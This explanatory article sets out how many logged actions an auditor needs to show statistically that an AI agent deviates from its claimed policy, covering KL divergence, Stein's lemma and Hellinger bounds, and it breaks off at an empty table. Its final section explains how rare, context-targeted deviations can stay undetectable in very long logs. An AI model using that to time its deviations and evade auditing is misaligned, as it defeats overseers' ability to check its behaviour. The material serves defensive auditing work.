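# How quickly a log can show that an AI agent deviates from its claimed policy

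## What is being compared when an agent is audited against its claimed policy?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as sending a message or placing an order. It chooses these actions partly at random, so it may act differently in the same situation. An agent's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action in each situation. Providers make claims about that policy, at least by implication, whenever they name the model and settings behind an agent. An auditor reads a log of the agent's actions and uses a statistical hypothesis test to decide whether the claimed policy plausibly produced it. The length of log needed depends mostly on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the actual and claimed policies. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced this quantity in 1951 as the average information per observation for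 telling two distributions apart.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to reorder supplies. At each step, the agent's *context* consists of the request, the suppliers' quotes and a record of its earlier actions. The agent then calls one tool, either to order from supplier A, B or C, to ask for another quote, or to pass the request to a human buyer. The provider states which model, settings and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request) the agent uses. An auditor working for the company reads a log of each context and action.

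The claim may be false for ordinary reasons. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for auditing agents through their tool calls, cites a survey in which 45.8% of 24 endpoints at third-party resellers failed an identity check. In one case, the reseller served GLM-4-9B instead of the advertised GPT-5. A changed prompt, a bug or further training can also alter the probabilities of the agent's actions. At this stage, the auditor counts any difference between the claimed policy P and the actual policy Q as a deviation, whatever its cause.

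### A policy is a probability distribution

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, and raising it flattens the distribution. The sampler draws one token at random from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new scores. A tool call is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) also defines a language model as a distribution over strings that factors token by token.

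An agent's policy depends on its decoding settings as well as its model. Suppose a single token decides between the three suppliers, and that at temperature 1 the probabilities are 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. At temperature 0.5 they become 78%, 20% and 2%, so the policy has changed even though the model's weights have not. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats a model as a distribution over outputs given both the prompt and the decoding settings, and starts from the hypothesis that the deployed model behaves identically to the declared one.

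One odd action is therefore weak evidence of deviation. If P gives some peculiar order a probability of 0.1% at each step, an agent that follows P will place at least one such order in 1,000 steps with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Running the claimed model once and comparing its action with the agent's is no better. As Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, two outputs may differ through randomness alone.

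If P gives an action probability zero, observing that action once is enough to reject P. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook on measuring evidence against a hypothesis, allows the evidence to be infinite in exactly this case. Softmax alone never gives a token probability zero, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. Zeros come from truncation, as in top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them until their total probability reaches p. With p at 0.85, the purchasing agent above can order from A or B but never from C, so a single order from C proves that it deviated from its claimed policy. If the provider claims plain softmax sampling, no log is impossible, and the auditor can at best make a false accusation very unlikely.

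### Two hypotheses and two errors

The auditor chooses between two hypotheses: the null hypothesis that the agent follows P at every step, and the alternative that it follows Q. A test is a rule, fixed in advance, that determines for every possible log whether to accuse the agent. The *false accusation rate*, α, is the probability of accusing an agent that follows its claimed policy, and the *miss rate*, β, is the probability of not accusing an agent that deviates.

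An auditor can easily eliminate either error alone. For example, an auditor who never accuses anyone has α = 0 and β = 1. One who ignores the log and accuses 5% of agents at random has α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, so a real test with α = 0.05 must have β below 0.95. For a log of a given length, lowering α raises β. Lowering both requires a longer or more informative log.

α is easy to misread. It is a rate among agents that follow their claimed policies, and it doesn't give the chance that an accused agent is one of them. Suppose 10 agents in 1,000 deviate and the auditor tests all of them with α = 0.05, the conventional value and the one that Wang and colleagues use, and β = 0.2. The test then catches 8 of the 10 and also accuses about 50 of the other 990, so that roughly six accusations in seven are false. An auditor who watches many agents therefore needs a much smaller α, and has to pay for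 it with a longer log.

### Evidence from one action

Among all tests with a given α, the one with the lowest β uses the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the log under Q divided by its probability under P. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this in 1933 for the case in which the tester can fully specify both distributions.

The probability of a whole log is the product of the probability of each action given its context and the probability of each supplier response, such as a new quote or an out-of-stock notice. Suppliers respond to the orders they get, whichever policy produced them, so the response probabilities are the same under both hypotheses and cancel in the ratio. This leaves the product, over all steps, of Q(action | context) / P(action | context), so the auditor doesn't need a model of the suppliers.

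Multiplying thousands of factors is awkward, but taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The *evidence* from one action is ln Q(action)/P(action), measured in nats. One nat in favour of deviation multiplies the odds of deviation by about 2.7, so an auditor who initially thinks deviation is 100 times less likely than compliance needs 4.6 nats to reach even odds. Turing (2015) scored evidence in a similar way in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper published decades after his death. He used decibans, about 4.3 of which make a nat. In one example, he considers whether a man died of heart failure. Dying in bed adds 4.3 decibans in favour, having a father who died of it adds 3.8, and having a bedroom on the ground floor adds 10. The total of 18.1 multiplies the odds by 64. Turing has to assume that the three facts are independent of one another given the cause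 of death. The auditor doesn't need this assumption, because each action's probability already accounts for the earlier actions in its context.

In a simplified case, the purchasing agent repeatedly chooses between two equivalent suppliers, A and B. The claimed policy P splits the orders evenly, but the actual policy Q sends 60% of them to A. This is equivalent to a coin that is claimed to be fair but lands heads 60% of the time.

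| Outcome | Claimed, P | Actual, Q | Evidence, ln Q/P | Weighted by Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (supplier A) | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.182 | +0.109 |
| Tails (supplier B) | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.223 | −0.089 |
| Average per toss | | | | +0.020 |

A head counts slightly against the claim of fairness, and a tail counts slightly more strongly for it. Because heads are more common, the evidence against fairness averages about 0.020 nats per toss, so the auditor needs about fifty tosses on average to accumulate one nat.

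The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on when the experimenter planned to stop, which is useful for an agent's log because the log has no planned end. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives an example with eight tosses, seven of them heads. By the traditional method, the result is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.035) if the experimenter planned eight tosses, but not significant (p = 0.078) if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, which in this sequence also happens at the eighth toss. The likelihood ratio is the same under either plan. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, compared with a fair one, it is 1.2^7 × 0.8, about 2.9, or 1.05 nats, which is hardly worth a mention on the scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed for such ratios.

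The evidence from a single toss has a standard deviation of 0.199 nats, about ten times its mean. The mean of the total evidence grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the two are equal after about 100 tosses, at close to 2 nats. Even then, in about 18% of logs from the 60% coin, the total evidence favours a fair coin, though in some of them only barely. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) also finds that the mean and variance of the evidence are comparable in its examples. It notes that Turing was aware of the problem but gives no general proof. A proof does exist for small deviations, showing that the variance is roughly twice the mean when Q is close to P.

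### The average evidence is the KL divergence

The average in the last row of the table has a name. The KL divergence of Q from P is

D(Q‖P) = Σ_a Q(a) ln [Q(a) / P(a)]

where the sum runs over all actions a. It is the average evidence per action against the claimed policy when the agent really follows Q. For an agent with many contexts, each context has its own divergence, and the figure that matters for the log is their average over the contexts that the agent actually meets. Stein's lemma, a classical theorem on testing, makes D(Q‖P) the exponential rate at which the false accusation rate can shrink as the log grows, while the miss rate stays fixed.

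One can also think of the divergence as the growth rate of a bet, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* relies heavily on this interpretation. For each dollar staked on a toss, a sceptic gets back 1.20 dollars after a head and 0.80 after a tail. If the coin is fair, the average return is one dollar, so someone who believes the coin is fair has no reason to refuse the bet. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a sceptic who keeps reinvesting the whole stake sees it grow by about 2% per toss in the long run, which corresponds to the divergence of 0.020 nats. According to a lemma in *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022), no other bet that is fair under P has a higher average logarithmic return under Q. D(Q‖P) therefore limits how fast an auditor can collect evidence of this kind, whatever the method.

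D(Q‖P) is never negative. The proof needs only the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which holds for every positive x. Applied to x = P(a)/Q(a), it gives

−D(Q‖P) = Σ_a Q(a) ln [P(a)/Q(a)] ≤ Σ_a Q(a) [P(a)/Q(a) − 1] = Σ_a P(a) − Σ_a Q(a) ≤ 0

with all sums over the actions that Q can take. The last step holds because the Q(a) add up to 1 and the P(a) to at most 1. Equality requires P and Q to be identical. Single actions can point the wrong way, as tails do, but on average a deviating agent always builds up evidence against its claimed policy, and any deviation that shows in the logged actions at all has a positive divergence.

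The divergence is also asymmetric. D(P‖Q) is the average evidence for the claimed policy when the agent does follow it. For the 60% coin the two directions are nearly equal, at 0.0201 and 0.0204 nats, as they generally are when P and Q are close. They can differ greatly when some outcomes have probabilities at or near zero. If the claim is a fair coin and the real coin always lands heads, D(Q‖P) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per toss. The evidence accumulates quickly, but the auditor never reaches certainty because a fair coin could produce any run of heads. If the claim is instead a coin that always lands heads and the real coin is fair, the first tail disproves the claim, and D(Q‖P) is infinite. In general, the divergence is infinite whenever Q sometimes does what P never does, as with the order from supplier C under truncated sampling, so a claimed policy that rules actions out is much easier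 to check than one that only makes them rare.

### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

All of this gives the auditor three advantages that real auditors seldom have, and they stay in force for now.

Computing P exactly is roughly feasible when the model is open and the auditor knows its prompt and settings. Many commercial services don't meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 82.8% of commercial agent platforms show the tool calls but conceal the model's reasoning. The probability of a tool call is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, which nobody can compute in full. Amini and colleagues describe the same obstacle in computing the KL divergence between two neural language models. That sum runs over infinitely many strings, so researchers estimate it from samples, and the simplest estimate can be negative. Customers may also not know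 the settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for checking from text alone which model a provider runs, starts from the observation that temperature, truncation, repetition penalties and default system prompts all shift the text that an honest provider returns. The auditor then has a family of acceptable policies rather than a single P, and ignoring this can produce false alarms. When Wang and colleagues had the claimed model answer under an added system prompt, two existing text-based tests wrongly reported a substitution in 67% and 53% of cases, against 7% for their own test of tool choices.

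The comparison assumes that the auditor knows Q, the policy the agent actually follows, as well as the claimed policy. An auditor who suspects a particular substitute model can approximate Q by running that model. Usually the auditor has to guess Q, and a wrong guess means a longer log is needed to detect the deviation.

Finally, the comparison assumes that the log is complete and unaltered. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives the examples of coin-toss data with the first few tails removed and of reporting only the best of several batches, which no method can correct for using the data alone. Selection can incriminate an agent that follows P as easily as it can protect one that doesn't. An auditor who receives only the purchasing agent's strangest orders will accuse it whatever its policy. The log therefore has to come from a system that neither the agent nor its provider can edit.

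## How many actions does it take to tell two known policies apart?

If an auditor has a complete log and both policies written out in full, which real auditors seldom do, the number of actions needed depends on the two error rates and on how much evidence each action provides. The usual estimate divides the total evidence those error rates require, in nats, by the KL divergence between the policies, which is the average evidence per action. An auditor who accepts one false accusation in a million and one missed deviating agent in ten needs at least 12.1 nats on average, so detecting a deviation worth 0.01 nats per action takes an average of at least 1,211 actions. This estimate is a minimum, and the true number is about 1.5 times as large for slight deviations and a thousand times as large for some rare deviations.

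### The Chernoff-Stein lemma

The estimate comes from a theorem about very long logs. *Information Theory and Statistics*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas, calls it the Chernoff-Stein lemma. It has two directions, one for each error:

- If the auditor holds the miss rate β fixed, the lowest achievable false accusation rate falls like exp(−n·D(Q‖P)) as the number of actions n grows.
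- If the auditor holds the false accusation rate α fixed, the lowest achievable miss rate falls like exp(−n·D(P‖Q)).

The relevant direction of the divergence depends on which error the auditor most wants to avoid. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* (2016) assume that a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm, so they fix the false alarm rate and minimize the miss rate. An auditor who tests thousands of agents, nearly all of them compliant, most needs to avoid false alarms, so D(Q‖P) matters more.

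The claim that the false accusation rate falls like exp(−n·D) describes only the exponent. The 60% coin from the previous section has a divergence of 0.0201 nats per toss, so exp(−n·D) is about 2 in a billion after 1,000 tosses. The best test with a 10% miss rate has a false accusation rate of about 2 in 10 million, a hundred times higher. The exponent per toss, −(ln α)/n, is about 0.015 at 1,000 tosses and 0.018 at 10,000, and slowly approaches 0.0201.

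The limit is the same for every fixed miss rate, so an auditor who accepts missing 99% of deviating agents gets the same exponent as one who accepts missing 1%. Accepting more misses reduces the number of actions needed, but the fraction saved shrinks toward zero as the log gets longer.

Another edition of *Information Theory and Statistics* and many papers call the result simply Stein's lemma. Statisticians also use that name for an identity about normal distributions that has no bearing on how long a log must be: if X is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then E[g(X)(X − μ)] = σ²·E[g′(X)] for suitable functions g.

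### Why the divergence sets the rate

The proof has three steps: identify the best test, show that it achieves the exponent, and show that no other test beats it.

The best test is the one that Neyman and Pearson found. Choose a cut-off c and accuse the agent whenever Q(log) > c·P(log). Let A be the set of logs on which this test accuses, and B the set on which some rival test accuses. Write 1_A for the function that equals 1 on logs in A and 0 elsewhere, and 1_B likewise. For every possible log,

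(1_A − 1_B)·(Q(log) − c·P(log)) ≥ 0

A log that only A contains has Q greater than c·P, a log that only B contains does not, and every other log contributes zero. Adding up over all logs gives

β_B − β_A ≥ c·(α_A − α_B)

If the rival makes no more false accusations than the likelihood ratio test, the right side is at least zero, so the rival misses at least as many deviating agents. The best test accuses when the total evidence exceeds a threshold t = ln c.

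The law of large numbers supplies the next step. When the agent really follows Q, the average evidence per action settles at D(Q‖P) as the log grows. So the auditor can set the threshold slightly below the expected total, at n·(D(Q‖P) − δ) for some small δ. The evidence against a deviating agent passes this threshold with a probability that approaches 1, which brings the miss rate below any fixed β. To bound the false accusations, note that every log above the threshold satisfies

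P(log) ≤ Q(log)·exp(−n·(D(Q‖P) − δ))

We can add this up over all the logs above the threshold. Their total probability under Q is at most 1, so their total probability under P, which is the false accusation rate, is at most exp(−n·(D(Q‖P) − δ)).

This argument also shows that a threshold of t nats keeps the false accusation rate at or below exp(−t) for a log of any length. A threshold of about 13.8 nats is enough to keep the rate to at most one in a million.

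No test does better. Any test with miss rate β accuses on logs with total probability 1 − β under Q. By the law of large numbers, nearly all of that probability lies on logs with less than n·(D(Q‖P) + δ) nats of evidence. For each such log, P(log) is at least Q(log)·exp(−n·(D(Q‖P) + δ)), so the false accusation rate is at least about (1 − β)·exp(−n·(D(Q‖P) + δ)). As δ shrinks, the exponents of the two bounds converge.

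*Information Theory and Statistics* proves the lemma with a slightly different test, which rejects the claim only if the average evidence is close to D(Q‖P), whether above or below it. According to the chapter, this test achieves the best exponent but isn't the best test for any particular log length. An auditor with a real log should therefore use the likelihood ratio test.

The textbook version of the lemma assumes independent draws from a single distribution, like coin tosses, but an agent's actions are not independent and identically distributed. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the lemma extends to processes that are stationary and ergodic, meaning that their statistics don't drift and their long-run averages settle. The exponent is then the divergence between the two policies over the whole log, divided by the log's length, in the limit of long logs. For the purchasing agent, this is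 again the average divergence over the contexts it meets.

### A minimum for every log length

A short argument gives a minimum number of actions that holds for any n, including n = 1. The lemma doesn't give a number for a log of ordinary length.

A test sorts all possible logs into two piles, "accuse" and "don't accuse". Under Q the piles have probabilities 1 − β and β. Under P they have probabilities α and 1 − α. The KL divergence between two distributions never rises when someone merges outcomes, because merging can only discard information. The divergence between the piles is therefore at most the divergence between the full logs, which is n·D(Q‖P) for independent actions. Written out and rearranged, this gives

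n ≥ [(1 − β)·ln((1 − β)/α) + β·ln(β/(1 − α))] / D(Q‖P)

The argument also holds when the actions depend on one another, with n·D(Q‖P) replaced by the sum of the expected divergences at each step when the agent follows Q.

With α at one in a million and β at 10%, the numerator is 0.9·ln(900,000) + 0.1·ln(0.1) = 12.34 − 0.23 = 12.1 nats. The table shows the resulting minimum number of actions for a range of divergences. For each divergence, the last two columns show a matching biased coin that the provider claims is fair, and the number of tosses the best test actually needs to reach these error rates.

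| D(Q‖P), nats per action | Minimum log length | Coin claimed fair, actual share of heads | Tosses really needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | none (a fair coin allows at most 0.69 nats) | – |
| 0.1 | 122 | 72% | about 180 |
| 0.01 | 1,211 | 57% | about 1,800 |
| 0.001 | 12,109 | 52.2% | about 18,200 |
| 0.0001 | 121,089 | 50.7% | about 182,000 |

Making the error rates stricter lengthens the log much less than shrinking the divergence by the same factor. For the conventional α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the numerator is 1.9 nats, and tightening these to α = one in a million and β = 0.1 makes the log about six times as long. Each further tenfold cut in the false accusation rate adds only about 2.1 nats, so a rate of one in a billion would need 18.3 nats in total. A tenfold smaller divergence makes the log ten times as long. For a nearly fair coin, the divergence is about twice the square of the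 bias, so halving the bias quadruples the number of tosses.

In some cases the auditor can reach the minimum exactly. Suppose an agent takes a certain action nine times in ten, but its claimed policy gives that action a one-in-a-million chance. If all other actions are merged into one, the divergence is 12.1 nats. The auditor needs to see only one action, and accuses the agent if it is the unlikely one. This test falsely accuses one time in a million and misses the deviation one time in ten, which are exactly the required error rates. So no general formula that uses only D(Q‖P) and the two error rates can be better.

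The same argument with P and Q exchanged gives another minimum, which must hold as well:

n ≥ [(1 − α)·ln((1 − α)/β) + α·ln(α/(1 − β))] / D(P‖Q)

At the same error rates, the minimum based on D(P‖Q) has a numerator of only 2.3 nats, because a 10% miss rate is a loose requirement. For the 60% coin this minimum is 113 tosses, which the auditor can ignore because the minimum based on D(Q‖P) is 602. The D(P‖Q) minimum becomes the larger of the two when D(P‖Q) is less than about a fifth of D(Q‖P).

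### When 12.1 nats are too few

The 60% coin needs about 900 tosses to reach these error rates, about 50% more than the minimum of 602. The minimum is based only on the average amount of evidence, but the amount varies from log to log. To miss no more than 10% of deviating agents, the auditor must allow for logs with less evidence than average.

For slight deviations one can work out the cost of this scatter directly. As the previous section noted, the variance of the evidence is then about twice its mean. Over a long log the total evidence follows a normal distribution quite closely. If the agent deviates, its mean is n·D and its variance 2n·D. If the agent complies, its mean is −n·D and its variance is again 2n·D. The threshold has to lie 4.75 standard deviations above the compliant mean for a false accusation rate of one in a million, and 1.28 standard deviations below the deviating mean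 for a miss rate of 10%. The gap between the means, 2n·D, must therefore equal 6.03 standard deviations:

2n·D = 6.03·√(2n·D), so n·D = 6.03²/2 ≈ 18.2

An auditor who expects a slight deviation spread over many actions should therefore plan for about 18.2 nats, the figure used for the last column of the table.

Volker Strassen worked out the general correction in 1962. For independent actions and a fixed miss rate, the lowest false accusation rate satisfies

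ln(1/α) ≈ n·D(Q‖P) − z·√(n·V) + ½·ln n

Here V is the variance of the evidence from one action when the agent follows Q, and z is the number of standard deviations corresponding to the chosen miss rate (1.28 for 10%). The leading term comes from the Chernoff-Stein lemma. The square-root term accounts for scatter in the evidence, and it matters less as the log grows because n·D grows faster than √n. For the 60% coin, D is 0.0201 and V is 0.0395. Solving for n gives about 900 tosses, which agrees with a direct calculation from the binomial distribution. Leaving out the ½·ln n term gives about 1,110.

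The lemma's estimate becomes accurate only slowly as the false accusation rate falls. An MIT OpenCourseWare example sets one error rate at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 10^−40, and gives the rule of thumb n ≈ ln(10^40)/D. For the 60% coin, with a false accusation rate of 10^−40, lower than any auditor would ask for, the rule gives about 4,600 tosses, but the best test needs about 6,700.

The estimate fails much more badly when most of the divergence comes from something that seldom happens. Suppose that once in 1,000 actions the purchasing agent sends a supplier a message that its claimed policy would almost never produce, with a probability of e^−10000. That is less extreme than it looks, because a message of 1,000 tokens reaches it if each token has a probability of e^−10, about 1 in 22,000. On all other actions the agent follows its claimed policy. The divergence is

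D(Q‖P) = 0.001·ln(0.001/e^−10000) + 0.999·ln(0.999/1) ≈ 10 nats

Dividing 12.1 by 10 gives two actions, which is far too few. The probability that the strange message hasn't appeared after n actions is 0.999^n, which falls to 10% only after about 2,300 actions. Until the message appears, the log contains almost no evidence, and each ordinary action counts 0.001 nats in the agent's favour. The message then adds 9,993 nats at once, hundreds of times more than the auditor needs. The average of 10 nats per action is correct, but it combines many logs that contain almost no evidence with a few that contain far more than needed.

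Strassen's formula accounts for the problem through the variance. The evidence from one action has a standard deviation of about 316 nats and a mean of 10, so the square-root term dominates until the log is long. Solving for n gives about 1,600 actions, which is the right order of magnitude and a thousand times better than the simple division, but still 30% too low. The formula treats the total evidence as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when the log contains at most two strange messages. In *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) similarly object that corrections based on moments of the likelihood ratio, such as its variance, are unlikely to give the required log length within a constant factor for every pair of policies.

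Exchanging P and Q in the formula for the minimum gives the right answer here. A compliant agent's log contains only ordinary actions, which are just 0.1% less likely under Q than under P, so D(P‖Q) is about 0.001 nats. Dividing 2.3 by 0.001 gives 2,300 actions.

Even the larger of the two minimums can be far too low. Suppose the claimed policy also places some harmless order once in a billion actions and the actual policy never does. D(P‖Q) is now infinite, so the formula no longer gives a minimum of 2,300 actions. In practice nothing has changed, since the auditor will almost certainly not see a one-in-a-billion order in a log of this length and still has to wait for the strange message. Both KL divergences can be enormous, or even infinite, while the policies remain hard to tell apart. The auditor needs a measure that a single very unlikely action can't inflate.

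### Equal error rates: the Hellinger divergence

The Hellinger divergence has this property. For policies P and Q it is

h²(P, Q) = ½·Σ_a (√P(a) − √Q(a))² = 1 − Σ_a √(P(a)·Q(a))

This measure lies between 0 and 1, and swapping P and Q does not change it. An action that Q takes with probability 0.001 can add at most about 0.0005 to it, however unlikely that action is under P.

It governs the log length when the auditor wants both error rates to be equally small. The test with the smallest sum of the two error rates accuses whenever the log is more likely under Q than under P, and that smallest sum is Σ min(P(log), Q(log)) over all possible logs. The smaller of two positive numbers is never greater than the square root of their product. For independent actions the sum of those square roots is a product of n equal factors, so

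α + β ≤ Σ √(P(log)·Q(log)) = (1 − h²)^n ≤ exp(−n·h²)

A log of ln(1/(α + β))/h² actions is therefore always long enough. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a lower limit on n, since it shows that every test has α + β ≥ ½·(1 − h²)^(2n). The two limits differ by a factor of little more than two when the errors are small. Pensia and colleagues state that when both error rates equal some δ of at most 1/4, the number of observations needed is ln(1/δ)/h², up to a constant factor. They require h² to be at most 0.125, which excludes pairs of policies so different that one or two actions could tell them apart.

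For the 60% coin, h² is 0.0051, about a quarter of the KL divergence, as it is whenever P and Q are close. With both error rates at one in a million, the lower and upper limits are about 1,200 and 2,600 tosses, and the best test needs about 2,200. Lowering the miss rate from 10% to one in a million therefore raises the number of tosses needed from 900 to 2,200. For the agent that sends a strange message once in 1,000 actions, h² is 0.0005. If the two error rates are to add up to no more than 10%, the limits are about 1,600 and 4,600 actions, and the true figure is 2,300. The harmless one-in-a-billion order barely changes h².

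There is a counterpart to the Chernoff-Stein lemma for an auditor who wants both errors to vanish together. *Information Theory and Statistics* shows that the best exponent is then the Chernoff information,

C(P, Q) = −min over λ between 0 and 1 of ln Σ_a P(a)^λ·Q(a)^(1−λ)

For the 60% coin this exponent is 0.0051 nats per toss, again about a quarter of the KL divergence. The same exponent applies to an auditor's overall probability of error, whatever the auditor's prior opinion of the agent, because in the chapter's words, "the effect of the prior is washed out for large sample sizes." This may not hold for logs of ordinary length, where the prior could still matter. A prior opinion that deviation is very unlikely corresponds to a demand for a very low false accusation rate.

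### Unequal error rates

Pensia and colleagues show that the Hellinger divergence alone doesn't determine how many observations are needed to tell two distributions apart. They compare Bernoulli(0), under which a certain outcome never occurs, with Bernoulli(ε), under which it occurs with a small probability ε. One of the two hypotheses has a small prior probability α, and the observer wants an overall error probability of α/10. If the unlikely hypothesis is Bernoulli(ε), about 1/ε observations are enough. If it is Bernoulli(0), the observer needs about log(1/α)/ε. The Hellinger divergence is the same in both cases, so it can't account for the extra factor of log(1/α).

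An auditor needs a longer log to catch an agent that has stopped doing something rare than one that has started. Suppose the claimed policy never orders from supplier C and the actual policy does so once in 1,000 actions. One such order proves the deviation, and 2,300 actions again give a 90% chance of seeing one. Now suppose the claimed policy passes one request in 1,000 to a human buyer and the actual policy never does. No single action can prove this deviation. The auditor sees only a log in which no request has reached a human, and a compliant agent would produce such a log of n actions with probability 0.999^n. That probability falls to one in a million after about 13,800 actions. With a false accusation rate α of one in a million and a 10% chance β of missing the deviation, the ratio of the two log lengths is ln(1/α)/ln(1/β), or about 6. The ratio grows as the auditor lowers α.

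Their formula for unequal error rates treats the two rates as a prior opinion. An auditor who wants error rates α and β behaves like one who initially gives deviation the probability

π = α/(α + β)

and wants an overall probability of error of αβ/(α + β). With α at one in a million and β at 10%, π is about 1 in 100,000. When β lies between about 1% and 12.5%, the required number of actions is, up to a constant factor,

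n ≈ 1 / (1 − Σ_a Q(a)^(1−λ)·P(a)^λ), with λ = ln 2 / (2·ln(1/π))

For the Hellinger divergence λ would be ½. Here, with π at 1 in 100,000, it is 0.03.

The formula's denominator equals the average, under Q, of 1 − exp(−λ × evidence). An action with much less than 1/λ nats of evidence (here, 33 nats) contributes about λ times its evidence, weighted by its probability under Q. If every action is like this, the denominator is close to λ·D(Q‖P), and the log length is inversely proportional to the KL divergence, as in the Chernoff-Stein lemma. An action with far more than 33 nats contributes about its probability under Q, which is the most it can contribute however much evidence it provides.

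The theorem's formula gives about 1,700 tosses for the 60% coin, where the best test needs 900, and about 1,000 actions for the agent with the strange message, where the auditor needs 2,300. Both answers are off by a factor of about two, in opposite directions. The theorem guarantees only that such factors stay bounded by a constant for all pairs of policies and all error rates in its range, while dividing 12.1 by D(Q‖P) has no such guarantee. For planning a particular audit, a direct calculation or a simulation is better than either formula.

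Equivalently, the number of actions needed is the auditor's initial uncertainty about whether the agent deviates, roughly π·ln(1/π) nats, divided by the mutual information between an action and the agent's true status. On average, one action reduces the uncertainty by at most this mutual information. A very unlikely action can add little beyond what it takes to overturn the auditor's initial belief, here about 11.5 nats, so the strange message counts for about 11.5 nats and the remaining 9,980 add almost nothing.

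This ratio is a lower limit because of Fano's inequality, a classical result. The expression with λ is an upper limit for the same kind of reason as with the Hellinger divergence. Pensia and colleagues' new result is that the two expressions agree up to a constant factor for every pair of distributions. They prove it by reducing the claim to distributions with only two outcomes and then checking those case by case.

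Once the miss rate β falls below roughly √α, which is 1 in 1,000 when α is one in a million, the required log length is again ln(1/β)/h², up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on the policies. Between √α and about 1%, splitting the log into several parts, running a laxer test on each and taking a majority vote is the best strategy, up to a constant factor. The Hellinger rule is therefore reliable if the auditor is nearly as strict about misses as about false accusations. Most of the difficulty arises when the auditor tolerates a fair number of misses but almost no false accusations.

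Systems often store a short label for each action instead of the action itself. According to the paper, labels chosen with both policies in mind lengthen the required log by at most a factor of about ln(n/π)/K, where K is the number of distinct labels and n is the number of actions needed when they are logged in full. Once K reaches about ln(n/π), the log grows by at most a constant factor. For n = 1,000 and π at 1 in 100,000, this takes about 18 labels. The guarantee doesn't cover labels chosen for another purpose, such as billing.

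The paper also examines how long a log an auditor needs to do slightly better than sticking to the initial opinion. A short log is often enough when the prior probabilities are equal. For unequal ones, Pensia and colleagues construct pairs of distributions for which no log up to a given length improves the verdict at all, although a log only a constant factor longer cuts the error to a quarter. A short log can fail because its evidence is too weak to outweigh the initial opinion. With the 60% coin, for example, an auditor who initially gives deviation a probability of 1 in 100,000 needs 11.5 nats of evidence to reach even odds, and each head provides 0.18. Even 63 heads in a row fall just short, so the first 63 tosses cannot change the verdict.

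## Why can a small, targeted deviation stay invisible in a very long log?

A log of 100,000 actions can contain almost no evidence of a deviation if the agent follows its claimed policy at nearly every step. Suppose an agent deviates in one context out of every 100,000, and each deviation provides 5 nats of evidence against the claimed policy. The log gains an average of 0.00005 nats per action, so an auditor who needs 12.1 nats has to read at least 242,000 actions. A deviation that affects every action but changes the probabilities only slightly can take just as long to detect, because random variation hides it.

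### How evidence adds up when actions depend on one another

The contexts that an agent meets depend on its earlier actions, but the divergence between two policies still adds up over the log, according to the *chain rule*:

D(log) = Σ_t E_Q[ D(Q(·|C_t) ‖ P(·|C_t)) ]

D(log) is the divergence between the distributions of whole logs under Q and P, C_t is the context at step t, and E_Q is the average over the logs that an agent following Q would produce.

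The proof starts from the total evidence in a log, which is the sum over all steps of ln[Q(action|context)/P(action|context)], because the suppliers' responses cancel. D(log) is the average of this sum under Q. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on one another, so we can treat each step separately. For step t, we first hold the context fixed and average over the actions the agent might take. The result is, by definition, the divergence between the two policies in that context. We then average over the contexts the agent might have reached by step t, which gives the formula.

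Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove the same rule for a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler's next choice depends on everything that has happened so far, as an agent's context does. They group the terms by machine, and an auditor can group them by context in the same way:

D(log) = Σ_c E_Q[N_c] · D_c

N_c is the number of times context c occurs in the log, and D_c is the divergence between the policies in that context. Garivier and his co-authors note that the rule also holds when the log's length depends on its contents, so an auditor may stop reading at any point. The 12.1-nat minimum then applies to the average length of the audit. They also show that a graded verdict can't provide more evidence than D(log). If the auditor gives each log a suspicion score between 0 and 1, D(log) is at least the divergence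 between two coins whose chances of heads are the average scores under Q and P.

If the policies differ by K nats in a fraction f of contexts and agree everywhere else, the average divergence is f·K nats per action. Because the averages are taken under Q, f is the fraction among the contexts that the deviating agent meets. Suppose the purchasing agent deviates only when supplier C has sent a quote, and one of its deviations is to ask C for more quotes. It then meets these contexts more often than a compliant agent would, so the evidence accumulates faster. If supplier C sends no quotes during the audit, the log has the same probability under both policies, and no test can tell them apart.

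Ordinary training can produce changes this concentrated. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning and found almost no divergence at more than 83% of token positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. Supervised fine-tuning, however, spread its changes much more widely.

### Four deviations

The table applies the rule to four deviations, allowing one false accusation in a million and one missed agent in ten. The minimum log length is 12.1 nats divided by the average divergence. The last column gives the length that a simple test needs to reach these error rates.

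| Deviation | Nats per action | Minimum log length | Length a simple test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
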